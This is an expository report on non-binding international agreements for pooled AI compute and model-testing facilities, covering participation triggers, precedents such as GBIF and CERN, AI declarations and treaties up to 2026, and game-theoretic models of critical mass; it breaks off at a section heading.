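# International agreements on shared AI infrastructure that take effect after a critical mass of signatories

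## What these agreements are and why states consider them

Under an international agreement on shared AI infrastructure, several governments jointly supply and use the resources needed for work on artificial intelligence. These may be large computers for training and running AI models, or the staff, software and secure machines for testing what the models can do. Governments can agree to share infrastructure by treaty, as European states did in the 1950s for CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They can also issue a joint declaration at a summit and leave the practical details for later. A middle option is a non-binding agreement that takes effect only once a critical mass of states has signed. The critical mass is the smallest group that makes the project worth its cost to each member.

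This design has four parts. The first is a non-binding text, which officials often call a memorandum of understanding. States sign it as a political commitment and take on no obligation under international law. The second is a trigger, the condition for starting, which might be ten signatures or enough promised money to cover 80 percent of the budget. Drafters can also name core signatories, states that must sign before anything starts. The third is the terms of accession, which set out how states can join later and what they must contribute. The fourth is a resource body, a committee or secretariat that collects what members offer, reviews requests to use it and reports on the use. This body can make recommendations, but it cannot order a member to pay or to hand over computing time.

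A non-binding agreement has no legal need for a trigger, but a trigger has a practical use. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $60 million a year, split equally among its members, and each interested government would pay up to $8 million to have it. If eight governments join, each pays $7.5 million and gains, but if only five join, each pays $12 million and would have been better off staying out. A government that signs first cannot know how many others will join, so it waits, and if they all wait, the laboratory never opens. A trigger of eight signatures lets a government sign early without the risk of being one of only five members.

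### Signing, ratifying, acceding and pledging

Most of the vocabulary comes from treaty law, though the meanings shift a little in a non-binding text. A minister who signs a treaty usually shows only that the state means to join. The state commits itself by ratifying the treaty, which in many countries requires a parliamentary vote first, and the treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. A non-binding agreement needs only signatures and takes effect as soon as they meet the agreed condition. This saves years, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of what a state will do, since its parliament may not have approved any funding by then.

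A state accedes to an agreement when it joins after the first members have signed or after the agreement has started. A state makes a pledge when it says it intends to supply something, such as money, computing time, staff or data, without a legal duty to deliver it. A government can sign without pledging anything, so a trigger that counts signatures is quite different from one that counts pledges.

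The depositary, typically a host government or an international organisation, keeps the original text, receives and counts signatures and accessions, tells the other states about each one, and announces the day the agreement takes effect. This work is clerical unless a signature is ambiguous. If an agreement needs eight signatures and the eighth minister signs "subject to budget approval", the start of the project may depend on whether the depositary counts that signature.

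### Testing models and sharing computers

These discussions involve two kinds of facility, which give governments very different reasons to join. A shared evaluation facility tests what AI models can do and what risks they pose. Its main product is information. Once the staff publish a finding, such as that a certain model can break into poorly defended computer networks, every government can act on it, including those that paid nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and they call enjoying it while others pay "free riding". Even with eight members, a ninth government could read the facility's published results for free instead of paying its share, about $6.7 million.

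A shared compute facility provides computing capacity, or "compute", and its members divide the time on it among their users. An hour used by one research group is unavailable to others, and the operator can refuse accounts to outsiders. That makes computing time a club good, a benefit that members can keep for themselves. A state that wants it has to join, so free riding is a much smaller worry. Members are more likely to quarrel over how many hours each gets.

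Real facilities will mix the two. Some test results are too dangerous to publish. Governments and companies that met in Paris in November 2026 committed to publishing only the non-sensitive ones, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported in *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Their evaluations are to focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control over AI systems. Much of what testers learn in those fields will presumably stay private, which gives states a reason to join. Shared compute can also benefit non-members, because members who use it to train a model together may decide to release the model publicly.

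### The case for pooling

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument for pooling. The memo has 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the lead drafter, Charles Martinet, who works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and at a French AI safety centre. The Paris Peace Forum (2025), which employs two of the authors, presented the memo on 24 November 2025 as a call to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent. The memo is advocacy, but it includes enough figures and caveats to test its argument.

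The memo is about "AI bridge powers", countries that have their own researchers, data and computers, but not on the scale that a leading model requires. It argues that such a country faces a choice between dependency and weakness. If the country builds its economy on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy its data, degrade the service or cut it off. If it limits its use of them to avoid this, it falls behind in productivity, science and defence. The memo also considers what a state could do alone. Buying access to closed models leaves the supplier in control. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the leading ones, though the memo is inconsistent about the gap, giving more than six months in one place and three months for certain capabilities in another. Backing a national company is expensive, and every country that does it duplicates what its neighbours are building. The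 remaining option is a partnership with other countries.

Abecassis and colleagues cite figures from the research group Epoch AI that show a wide gap in computing power. In October 2025 the United States had AI chips equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard unit for such counts, and China had the equivalent of 231,000. The other six members of the G7 together had 79,000, roughly 7 percent of the American figure. Bridge powers outside the G7, such as South Korea and India, would add to that, but Abecassis and colleagues do not calculate a total for all the bridge powers.

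The argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or thirty do, so countries can share that cost. The cost of using the model grows with the number of users, and each country can cover its own. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. Ten states that split the 2028 run equally would pay $660 million each. But staying at the frontier takes several runs for each generation of models, along with many failed experiments and the hardware to run them on. The projected price of the largest computing cluster rises from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same three years.

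Under the proposal, states would pool talent and data as well as compute. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers have ties to countries other than the United States and China. That includes anyone who comes from such a country, wherever they now work, such as a French researcher at a Californian company, so the figure is a better measure of whom a partnership might try to recruit than of whom it has. The case for pooling data is more modest. Most training text is already public, but states could usefully share the cost of cleaning it and paying experts to label it, as well as specialised collections that companies do not have.

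Under the proposal, the organisation would have a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, with other computers linked across borders. Members would contribute money, machines, data or staff, and their access to the results could depend on how much they put in, a proportional arrangement somewhat like CERN's member payments. States could take part at different levels, from founding member to research partner. The founders would decide whether the resulting models are licensed or open to all.

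Abecassis and colleagues think such a group probably has enough computing capacity within reach to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that staying at the frontier will probably take much more investment. Judging by their figures, the need for investment seems the more important point. They value the European Union's commitments to AI computing at somewhat over €20 billion, which is about what they project one leading cluster will cost in 2028, and they note that a leading company may undertake several such projects in a year. The five European "gigafactories" they describe would each hold at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027. Together that is at least half a million chips, or around half of what the United States already had in October 2025, though the comparison is rough because newer chips count for more than one H100. Most of the chips would also have to come from American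 companies, and the US government could block the sale.

The projections may also be low. In its notes, the memo warns that its method has significant limitations and lists much higher forecasts. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expected training runs to cost $5 to 10 billion by 2026, while the memo projects $1.15 billion. If Amodei's range is closer, the cost of entry for a partnership in 2028 would be several times what its founders would have budgeted.

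Abecassis and colleagues respond that success does not depend on money alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the leading models while spending less, and Meta appears to have struggled despite abundant computing power because it had too few top researchers. A partnership could bet on new methods instead of matching scale. These are fair points, but DeepSeek and Mistral are fast-moving companies, each under a single management, and Abecassis and colleagues say that precedents such as CERN would need a lot of adaptation to be fast enough. They add that a partnership that never reached the frontier would still leave its members with trained people, good datasets and useful infrastructure, but they concede that only models competitive with the best would reduce the dependency that is their main reason for pooling resources.

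This doubt applies much less to the more modest facilities that a non-binding agreement is likely to create. A computer for university researchers does not have to compete with anyone. While a testing laboratory must keep up with the models it tests, this depends far more on skilled staff and access to the models than on a $20 billion cluster. Developers control that access, so states planning such a laboratory need an understanding with a few companies as well as with each other.

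### What governments had signed by December 2026

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI looks like the broadest agreement on sharing AI resources, with 92 backers. It came out of the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, from a working group of over 30 countries chaired by Saurabh Garg, an Indian official. According to the notes to a Carnegie India podcast, Singh and Garg (2026), *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, the group was concerned about compute concentrated in a few places, poor access to good data, and dependence on foreign platforms.

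The 92 names, however, are on the summit's final declaration, not the Charter. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations fund for agriculture "take note of" the Charter as a voluntary and non-binding framework. Taking note of a document is about the weakest way to acknowledge it in a diplomatic text. The Indian Express, in *India AI Impact Summit*, reported 88 signatories and wrote that they had agreed to the Charter, which goes further than the declaration's wording. The newspaper also reported that the United States and the United Kingdom, both on the New Delhi list, had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit in Paris. China, Russia and Iran are also on the list. Some of these countries would probably not have signed a text with firmer promises.

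The working group's other product is MAITRI, a platform meant to connect governments and researchers with shared compute, data and models. It was still a proposal at a summit session on 20 February, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Speakers there pointed to India's plan to deploy more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI, as public infrastructure. That is a national programme, and a foreign university has no right to use it unless India grants one.

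Canada and Germany chose a smaller arrangement, with two members and a narrower purpose. On 14 February 2026, at the Munich Security Conference, their digital ministers Evan Solomon and Karsten Wildberger signed a Joint Declaration of Intent on AI and announced a Sovereign Technology Alliance. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), the two countries plan to cooperate on secure compute infrastructure, research and its commercial use, and the training of skilled people. The Alliance could grow, since its purpose is to coordinate with "trusted partners" to reduce their dependence on foreign technology, but neither minister explained how a third country would become a partner. The announcement also does not specify whether expanding compute together would mean building a joint machine, sharing access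 to two national ones, or only exchanging plans.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, issued on 9 November 2026, concerns testing more than computers. Reports differ slightly on who signed it. *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), from the Turkish broadcaster A Haber, relied on the Canadian prime minister's office and named the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society groups. Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counted Japan among the endorsers. According to ABC Color, Japan's leader took part in the meeting, as did Britain's, which may explain the confusion. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the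 same six states as A Haber and notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta are missing.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on the existing international network of AI evaluators. Test results that are safe to publish will go into a public repository in a standard format, and governments and companies will warn each other early about serious incidents. Developers agreed to let qualified outside experts evaluate their systems. These commitments would produce nearly what a shared evaluation facility would, but they include no joint staff or secure computers. ABC Color mentions only that the signatories will study a specific mechanism for international cooperation. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that there was nothing wrong with the statement, but that it would never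 work without people to follow it up. His objection is partly about regulation, which no agreement of this type can provide, but a resource body could provide the missing staff without any power to give orders.

On the points that matter most to a drafter, the three compare as follows.

| | Money | Trigger | Terms for joining later | Body to manage resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Charter | None in the summit declaration | None in the summit declaration | None in the summit declaration | MAITRI, a proposed platform |
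| Sovereign Technology Alliance | No sum in the announcement | None in the announcement | Open to "trusted partners", without criteria | None in the announcement |
| Paris Call | No sum in press reports | None in press reports | Open to new signatories | None yet; a cooperation mechanism is under study |

All three started immediately with the participants they had. This carried little risk, since nobody had made commitments that would be wasted if others stayed out. Other groups have grown the same way. Pax Silica, an American initiative on the supply chains behind AI, grew from a handful of countries to at least 20 and the European Union by June 2026, as The National reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). China has meanwhile promoted a standing body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

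No publicly known AI agreement, signed or proposed, appears to combine a non-binding text, a trigger, terms of accession and a resource body, though a draft may be circulating between ministries. The trigger is the rarest of the four. Even Abecassis and colleagues, who discuss costs, facilities and licences, do not specify which states, or how many, would have to join before any of them starts to pay.

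## Choosing between a non-binding text and a treaty

A non-binding agreement can start without waiting for parliaments, but it leaves members without some legal tools that a laboratory or computing centre needs almost from its first day, such as the ability to sign a lease.

### What makes a text non-binding

Judges decide whether a document is a treaty by looking at its wording and the circumstances in which governments signed it, not at its title alone, and some memoranda of understanding are treaties. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that the minutes of a 1990 meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement. Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to make one, but the court held that his private intentions made no difference because he had signed a text recording commitments by his government. Drafters who want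 no legal obligations therefore have to say so in the text and word the rest of it to match.

The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) is a good model for a non-binding agreement. Governments and museums use this network, which has a small central secretariat in Copenhagen, to publish records of plants, animals and other species. It has run on a non-binding memorandum since 1 March 2001, which probably makes it the closest precedent for an AI facility set up the same way. Under paragraph 2.5 of the version for 2007 to 2011, the *Memorandum of Understanding for the Global Biodiversity Information Facility* (2006), the document is "not legally binding and will have no effect as a legal or political ...".

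The memorandum uses non-binding language throughout. Its signers are "Participants" rather than parties. They "should seek to" share data, and their payments are "suggested" contributions. A country "associates" or "disassociates" itself rather than acceding or withdrawing. The word "must" usually states a condition; for example, a country must pay on time to keep its vote. The voting members can amend anything except paragraph 2.5 by consensus at any time, so they would have to write a new agreement if they wanted a binding one.

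How states join also matters to the choice. A GBIF member needs only to sign, and GBIF's *Become a member* says a minister, a senior official or a designated national agency can do so. *Memorandum of Understanding for the Global Biodiversity Information Facility*, an entry in the public register of New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade, accordingly calls the memorandum an "Arrangement" and gives a date of entry into effect, not entry into force.

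### What the members give up

If a treaty obliges each member to pay a share of the budget, an unpaid share is a debt under international law, but it can be hard to collect. An international court can usually hear a claim against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction, and many treaties give no court jurisdiction over disputes. For example, the recent agreement founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization is a treaty with annual contributions, but according to Сытник's column *Интеллектуальное большинство* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, members are to settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.

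International organisations more often suspend the vote of a member that fails to pay, and they don't need a treaty to do so. Under the UN Charter, which is a treaty, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach two full years of contributions. GBIF was not founded by treaty, but its members also lose their vote if they pay more than six months late.

The effect on budgets is more serious. In most countries parliament votes the money every year, even under a treaty. But a finance ministry that wants to cut a treaty contribution has to propose breaking a legal obligation, which it doesn't under a memorandum. GBIF could manage with a memorandum because its costs were small and mostly for staff. A shared compute facility that has signed a five-year contract for chips or electricity would be much more exposed if one member cut its contribution in a bad budget year.

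A non-binding text also cannot create legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, employ people, sign contracts and appear in court. A treaty can give this to a new organisation directly. Under a memorandum, a body that already has legal personality, in practice the host institution, must lend it or arrange it under national law. GBIF's memorandum requires the host to "obtain or provide legal status" for the secretariat. The secretariat can then employ its own staff and hold the members' money in a central fund, and its executive secretary can sign contracts within limits that the governing board sets. Those activities fall under the law of the host country. Under the memorandum, neither the host nor its staff can commit the other members to spending beyond what is in the central fund. CERN, which has legal personality under its own treaty, acts as host for the computing grid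 of the Large Hadron Collider.

The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) came into existence on 1 March 2001 without a host. Its board chose Copenhagen in mid-June and selected Edwards as the first executive secretary in September, and in early December the secretariat was still advertising for two deputy directors and four programme officers (Edwards, 2001, *Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF)*, a talk given in Bonn that December). The delay did little harm to a network of databases that museums were already running. An AI testing laboratory without a host could not buy a secure server or sign a confidentiality agreement with a developer, so the drafters should arrange a host before the agreement takes effect.

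Immunities are the hardest part of a treaty to replace. Treaty organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits, and the host state's police and courts cannot seize their files. A secretariat under ordinary national law has neither protection unless the host state grants it by separate legislation, which its parliament can later repeal. This hardly matters for species records, but a shared evaluation facility might hold unpublished findings on how a model helps with biological weapons, and confidential material from the company that built it. A court in the host country could order the facility to disclose that material, and the host's security services might be able to obtain it legally. Other members would have to decide how far they trust the host, and a developer would probably do the same before handing over a model.

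### GBIF in practice

An OECD working group proposed GBIF. According to BELSPO (2001), Belgium's science policy office, ministers endorsed the plan in June 1999, an interim steering committee finished its work in December 2000, and the facility started on 1 March 2001. New Zealand signed on 22 February, and GBIF lists Australia and Belgium as joining the same month. The timing of these signatures is equally consistent with a trigger that the last few signers met and with a start date that everyone had agreed in advance and hurried to meet. GBIF's beginnings are therefore better evidence about legal form than about triggers.

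By 1 December 2001 it had 21 voting and 19 associate participants, according to Edwards. Only countries that pay can be voting participants. Countries that have not yet decided to pay can be associates, as can international organisations and "economies", the diplomatic term that allowed Taiwan to take part. Associates can speak at board meetings but not vote. If the board cannot reach consensus, it normally decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, though a few matters, such as changing the scale of payments, always need consensus.

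The contribution scale for 2007 to 2011 was based on gross domestic product (GDP). For a country that became a voting participant in 2007, the contribution was €121 per $1 billion of its latest GDP, or €24,200 for an economy of $200 billion. The country could pay half of that in the first year and still vote. The rate rose each year, reaching €177.36 in 2011. Countries with a GDP per head below $10,000 could pay half throughout. The minimum contribution was €500, and no country's basic contribution could exceed 23.5 percent of the core budget.

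The United States had that cap in practice, though not formally. Its contribution rose from €646,300 in 2007 to €947,300 in 2011, averaging €808,900 a year. The 2007 figure matches 23.5 percent of a €2.75 million budget. Without a cap, the formula would have produced roughly €1.4 million. Japan, with an economy less than half the size, paid €556,600. Nicaragua and Equatorial Guinea paid €500 each, and each had one vote, the same as the United States.

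Equal votes despite such unequal payments were tolerable when GBIF cost about €3 million a year in total. They would be harder to defend at a testing laboratory whose members each pay $7.5 million, several times what GBIF's largest contributor gave in an average year.

The memorandum also treats GBIF as an open facility in which outsiders should have the same access to data as participants, so a country that stopped paying lost its vote but could still use everything. The arrangement worked anyway, perhaps because the central budget covered only a small part of the effort. Participants paid for their own staff and databases, many of which would have existed without GBIF. Edwards said in the Bonn talk that the "real work" took place mainly outside the secretariat.

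#### The renewal of 2006

GBIF's first memorandum covered only five years, so in 2006 the members had to decide whether to continue. The board approved a new text in Cape Town in April and its financial annex in Madrid in June, and opened the new memorandum for signature on 18 June. By 2 October, nine voting participants, two associate countries and eight associate organisations had signed, and seven more voting participants had sent letters of intent. The board met in Iquitos, Peru, that week and, after hearing from the delegations, concluded that this was "sufficient commitment" to continue. The new memorandum took effect on 1 January 2007.

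Nine of GBIF's 26 voting participants that year had signed, about a third, and the letters brought the total to 16, or just over 60 percent. The 2007 text set no numerical threshold, so the board made a judgement from signatures, letters and what it heard at the meeting. This let it count a government that was clearly going to sign but whose paperwork was slow. A strict trigger of, say, 14 signatures might have shut down a working facility because a few ministries sent their letters late.

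The number of signers can be a poor guide to how much of the funding they would cover. Under the payment scale, the nine signers would have covered about 78 percent of the contributions listed for 2007 if they had been the nine largest contributors, but 3 percent if they had been the nine smallest. The board members could see which countries had signed and presumably took that into account. A depositary who only counts signatures could not, which is a reason to choose carefully what a trigger measures.

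#### Joining and leaving

Under the 2007 text, any country could join and became a participant when it signed. GBIF has since tightened the terms. A government now sends a letter of intent and signs only after the executive committee has checked the letter against the rules. Associate countries could previously stay associates indefinitely. Argentina was one from March 2002 until it became a voting participant in September 2007. The limit is now five years, after which a country has to start paying, become an observer or leave.

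Leaving is easy because a participant only has to write to the board and give a departure date, with no notice period or exit fee. The other members' contributions stay the same unless the board agrees by consensus to change them, so a departure first reduces funding for the work programme. If the United States had left in 2007, the arrangement would have lost about a fifth of its listed contributions. Members can also end the arrangement by consensus. The secretariat then sells its assets and divides the proceeds among the members in proportion to their total contributions.

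The members updated the memorandum again in 2012, and GBIF still runs on that version. They kept the clause saying that the memorandum has no legal effect almost word for word. After more than ten years of cooperation, they also moved further away from a binding duty to pay by adding a clause that describes the basic contributions as "voluntary contributions decided by each Voting Participant".

### How long two AI treaties have taken

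The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and creates no shared facility, but it shows how long ratification can take. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It enters into force a little over three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states.

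By 23 October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union had ratified it on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required in total but not towards the three required from member states. If the other four had been made the next day, the convention would have entered into force in February 2027, 29 months after it opened for signature.

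*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews, dates the start of work on the Council of Europe's AI treaty to September 2019, when the Council set up an advisory committee. The committee recommended a binding treaty in December 2020. Formal negotiations were due to begin in 2022, but European Commission officials deliberately slowed them until EU governments had agreed on a mandate that November, and they got properly under way only in spring 2023. A non-binding text would still have faced some of this delay, since large governments also need to agree on a position before they sign a memorandum. GBIF took 21 months from the ministers' endorsement to its first day, but it did not have to wait again after the signatures.

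The World AI Cooperation Organization is also a treaty body, but it has moved much faster. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more signed at the end of July. One of them, Georgia, had also signed the Council of Europe convention. By 12 August the Chinese foreign minister was referring to 38 founding states. None of them is a member of the G7 or the EU.

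The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications (Article 15), which Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks could cause trouble. The organisation's council needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum. It decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting. Magliveras calculates that with 29 members, 13 votes could carry a decision, though rounding up gives 14. With three members, the same rules would let any two governments decide, and their early decisions would presumably include the rules of procedure that later members would inherit. A government that signed in July but is still waiting for its parliament to approve the treaty would have no vote on those decisions.

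China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first founding member to do so. Russia's government followed by decree, but as of 18 November its foreign ministry still had to notify China, the depositary, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. A third approval would be enough to bring the agreement into force. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. No third ratification was publicly known by early December, though a small state could have deposited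 one without attracting attention.

| Agreement | Form | Opened for signature | Condition for starting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBIF memorandum for 2007–2011 | Non-binding | 18 June 2006 | Fixed date, after the board judged support sufficient | In effect on 1 January 2007 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Treaty | 5 September 2024 | Five ratifications, three from member states | One ratification by 23 October 2026 |
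| World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty | 16 July 2026 | Three ratifications | China and Russia had approved it by 18 November 2026 |

The gap between the two treaties shows that legal form does not explain every delay. China wanted its organisation running, its government could approve the agreement in under four months, and the treaty needed only three ratifications, including China's own. The Council of Europe's treaty needed five, from governments with slower parliaments and less at stake. A treaty that needs few ratifications and has an eager host can start about as quickly as a memorandum. But a treaty cannot start quickly with many members, and a facility that needs eight members to share the cost gains little from an agreement that three can bring into force.

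### Whether states keep binding promises better

A non-binding text would not be worth the months it saves if governments broke non-binding promises far more often than binding ones. The effect of a text's legal form is difficult to measure because governments choose the form. A government that fully intends to pay gives up little by signing a treaty, while one with doubts will push for a non-binding memorandum. If treaty members pay more reliably, the treaty may not be the reason.

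Political scientists have debated this problem using an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions. In 2005, Jana von Stein used a statistical method meant to account for the unobserved conditions that lead a government to accept the rule, and the legal commitment then seemed to have little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded the same year by comparing closely matched countries, and still found an effect. These studies all concerned who accepts a binding rule, and none compared a memorandum with a treaty. But if the effect of a legal commitment is this hard to isolate in a field with decades of good data, a simple comparison of compliance rates between memoranda and treaties deserves little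 trust.

The Council of Europe convention will produce misleading evidence of this kind. Hoxtell reports that EU officials knew during the negotiations that complying with the EU's AI Act would satisfy the convention. When the EU ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through that same act. The EU will therefore comply almost automatically, and it would have behaved in much the same way without the convention.

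Governments also adjust what they promise depending on whether the text is binding. In negotiations over the convention, American negotiators wanted high-level principles and a focus on governments' own use of AI, partly because Congress had not settled its own approach to companies. Many EU governments accepted a less demanding text because they cared more about broad participation. Civil society groups warned that the convention could become a declaration of principles with little binding force. Hoxtell expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit what it achieves.

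For shared infrastructure, a high compliance rate can therefore hide a poor result. Suppose a government would promise 50,000 hours of computing time in a treaty, because it is certain it can deliver them, or 100,000 in a non-binding memorandum. If it would deliver all 50,000 under the treaty and 80,000 under the memorandum, users are better off with the memorandum, even though the government breaks its promise. If it would deliver only 30,000 under the memorandum, they are better off with the treaty. Members of a shared facility should care about the hours they receive, but they also need to know in advance roughly how many to expect, and a binding promise helps with that even if it is smaller.

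GBIF is evidence that a non-binding text can sustain a facility for 25 years. Its voting membership grew from 21 at the end of 2001 to 26 in 2006, and governments renewed it twice. But members were asked for small sums, for work that suited them anyway, and similar schemes that ended sooner are easy to overlook because they left little behind. GBIF is therefore weak evidence that eight governments would keep paying $7.5 million each through a change of ministers and a recession.

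Drafters can also divide the terms among several documents, as GBIF does. Its memorandum sets out what the members intend, a separate arrangement with the host covers premises and services, and each voting member negotiates a financial arrangement with the secretariat that sets its amount and duration. An AI facility could keep a non-binding memorandum for the whole group and turn the financial arrangements into enforceable grant contracts under the host country's law, for three or five years at a time. Governments sign such contracts routinely, and a ministry can often do so within a budget that parliament has already approved. The host could then borrow or make purchases on the strength of legally committed funds. These contracts cannot provide immunity from the host's courts, so the case for a treaty is much stronger for a facility meant to store the most dangerous test results than for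 one that rents out computing time to universities.

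## Working out when a critical mass is enough

Suppose twelve states are considering a testing facility that costs €120 million a year. The members would split the cost equally, and the facility would be worth €20 million a year to each of the twelve. With five members, each would pay €24 million and lose money. With six, each would pay €20 million and break even. With seven, each would pay about €17.1 million and gain about €2.9 million, so seven is the critical mass.

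It is harder to say whether seven states will sign. That depends on what a state gets if it stays out and on what it expects the others to do. Economists and sociologists have modelled both, and some have tested the models in experiments where students played games for money.

### The smallest group that gains

The economist Thomas Schelling put this reasoning into a general model of choices in which each person either joins or stays out (Schelling 1973, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*). He assumed that all participants are alike and that only the number of joiners matters. He also assumed that everyone gains when more of the others join, but that each person would individually rather stay out. In his model, k is the size of the critical mass, whose members gain even though outsiders gain more.

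One of Schelling's examples is very close to the testing facility. Some whalers want a lighthouse, and its light is worth the same to each ship however many ships use it. A large enough group of owners can therefore share the cost, even if the rest of the fleet uses the light for free. With a limit on catches, the number of ships that stay out is decisive, because if enough ships ignore the limit, those that respect it gain nothing. A shared facility is the easier problem because a state that stays out does not make the facility any worse. An agreement to limit the training of AI models would be closer to the limit on catches.

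### What a state gets by staying out

An outsider gets the full €20 million of benefit if the results are public, and nothing if access is for members only.

| Members | Each member pays | Each member gains | Each outsider gains if results are public | Each outsider gains if access is for members only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | €20.0m | €0 | €20m | €0 |
| 7 | €17.1m | €2.9m | €20m | €0 |
| 8 | €15.0m | €5.0m | €20m | €0 |
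| 10 | €12.0m | €8.0m | €20m | €0 |
| 12 | €10.0m | €10.0m | no outsiders | no outsiders |

If the facility's results are public, a large group will tend to shrink. A member of a group of eight gains €5 million, but it would gain €20 million if it left and the other seven carried on. A member of a group of seven would also gain more by leaving if the other six carried on, although those six would only break even. The group stops shrinking at six, because if another member left, the remaining five would lose money and close the facility.

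With a trigger of seven, states stop dropping out one step earlier, when seven remain. If exactly seven are ready to sign, any state that refuses prevents the facility from opening and loses its own €2.9 million gain. The other five states benefit without signing, since signing as the eighth would cost a government €15 million.

The model does not predict which seven of the twelve states will sign. There are 792 possible groups of seven, and every state would rather be one of the five outside. The economist David McEvoy explained in *Not it* (2010) that, in theory, states should hurry to rule themselves out, because once five have publicly refused, the others must pay or go without the infrastructure. In his experiment, people opted out faster when free riding earned them more.

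If access is for members only, joining is worth the cost for any state that expects at least six others to join. Members have no reason to leave, and they welcome latecomers because each one lowers everyone's bill. All twelve joining and none joining are both equilibria, meaning that no state would want to change its choice alone. In the second case, a state that joined alone would face the whole €120 million. The main effect of a trigger of seven is to remove this risk for the first states to sign.

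The example is a little too optimistic for shared computers, because it assumes that each member's benefit stays at €20 million however many others join. If a computer has a fixed number of hours to divide, each new member reduces what the others pay but also the time they get. The case for a large group then depends on economies of scale, or on projects that need the whole machine at once.

### Why states would agree to a minimum

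The economist Scott Barrett applied this reasoning to environmental treaties in 1994 and found that large groups are stable mainly when there is less to gain from them. *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2016) summarises his model with an example in which ten players can each contribute to a public good, and every contribution is worth 3 to each of the ten. If contributing costs 7, three contributors are enough to make it worthwhile, because each receives 9. That group is stable, since a fourth player would pay 7 to receive only 3 more. Its members gain 2 each, although all ten players would gain 23 each if everyone contributed. If contributing costs 15.1, the stable group grows to six, but full cooperation would bring each player only 14.9.

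A minimum participation clause can hold together a group larger than Barrett's. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asked why states accept such clauses, even when they do not intend to sign. In their model, states set the minimum before deciding whether to join, and they choose one that produces a real but partial coalition. States that expect to stay outside accept the clause because they benefit when the others commit to acting as a larger group.

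McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, give a simpler version. Let n be the number of states, s the number that join, b the benefit of one contribution to each state, and c its cost. A state that does not yet know whether it will be inside has a chance of s/n of having to pay, so its expected gain is

bs − c(s/n).

Each additional member raises a state's expected gain by b − c/n. This is positive whenever states gain from full cooperation, so states that care only about their expected gain should vote for the largest minimum membership that still adds to the public good.

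The result does not apply to the twelve states, because their total bill is fixed. With a trigger of T, a state has a T/12 chance of being a member, and each member pays €120 million/T, so a state's expected payment is €10 million for any T. Its expected gain is therefore also €10 million whether the trigger is seven, ten or twelve, as long as the facility opens. A high trigger spreads the bill more fairly, but it adds nothing to the total gain and makes failure more likely.

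### When some states will move before others

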